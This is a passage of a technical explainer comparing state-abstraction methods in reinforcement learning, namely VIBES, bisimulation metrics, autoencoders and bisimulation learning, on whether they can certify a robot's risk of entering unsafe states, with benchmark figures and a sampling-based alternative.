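VIBES achieved an average return of 701 after 500,000 steps on six control tasks with distracting videos, changing colours and a moving camera. The 2024 method that samples independent next states reached 599, and an earlier method based on bisimulation metrics reached 68. Without the competing network, VIBES still reached 606, so much of its advantage over the bisimulation-metric method comes from other parts of the design.

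In a separate robot-arm task, only 8% of an image's nearest neighbours in the encoder's output had the same background, compared with 41% for DreamerV3, a standard method that learns to reconstruct images. This suggests that the encoder mostly discards the background, but it may also discard information about dangers that don't affect the reward. If a robot gets no reward either in a pit or after stopping safely, a bisimulation based on rewards alone can merge the two states.

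### Which methods could certify a risk limit

| Method | What it needs | What its guarantee covers | Use for a risk limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autoencoder | A trained policy, labels and recorded runs | Average error in discounted risk over visited states | Possible in principle, but the measured losses are too high |
| Bisimulation learning | A known deterministic system and labels | Every state, with no error | Proves whether the system can ever become unsafe |
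| Bisimulation metrics and VIBES | Recorded runs and rewards | Differences in reward for an exact metric, or equal behaviour for an exact bisimulation | No bound on risk |

As the first section showed, an exact bisimulation preserves risk. *Compositional Behavioral Semantics for State Abstraction in Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Luo and Baltieri, 2026) proves a similar result for a broad class of properties, including safety conditions. The paper calls preserving the dynamics exactly a strong requirement that not all abstractions meet. Bisimulation learning proves that an abstraction meets a version of this requirement that ignores timing, whereas training a neural network usually leaves some error.

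A metric could in principle measure risk if the reward were 1 for entering an unsafe state and 0 otherwise. The expected reward would then be the discounted risk, and the distance between two states would limit how much their discounted risks differ. But a network learns these distances only approximately, from sampled pairs, so a certificate would also need a bound on the network's error, including for states not in the recordings.

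The autoencoder's transition loss would have to be about 0.000005 for the model's discounted risk at the start to be off by at most 0.01, assuming runs last 20 steps on average and γ is 0.99. That is roughly 40,000 times lower than the best typical value in the tests.

To check only whether a fixed policy meets one risk limit, it is easier to run the policy and count accidents than to build an abstract model. If 299 independent runs end without an accident, the risk per run is below 1% with 95% confidence. But Delgrange and colleagues see the main strength of their approach as giving the user a model for checking any property of interest. An engineer could use the model to find which situations lead to failure, then test them in the real environment.
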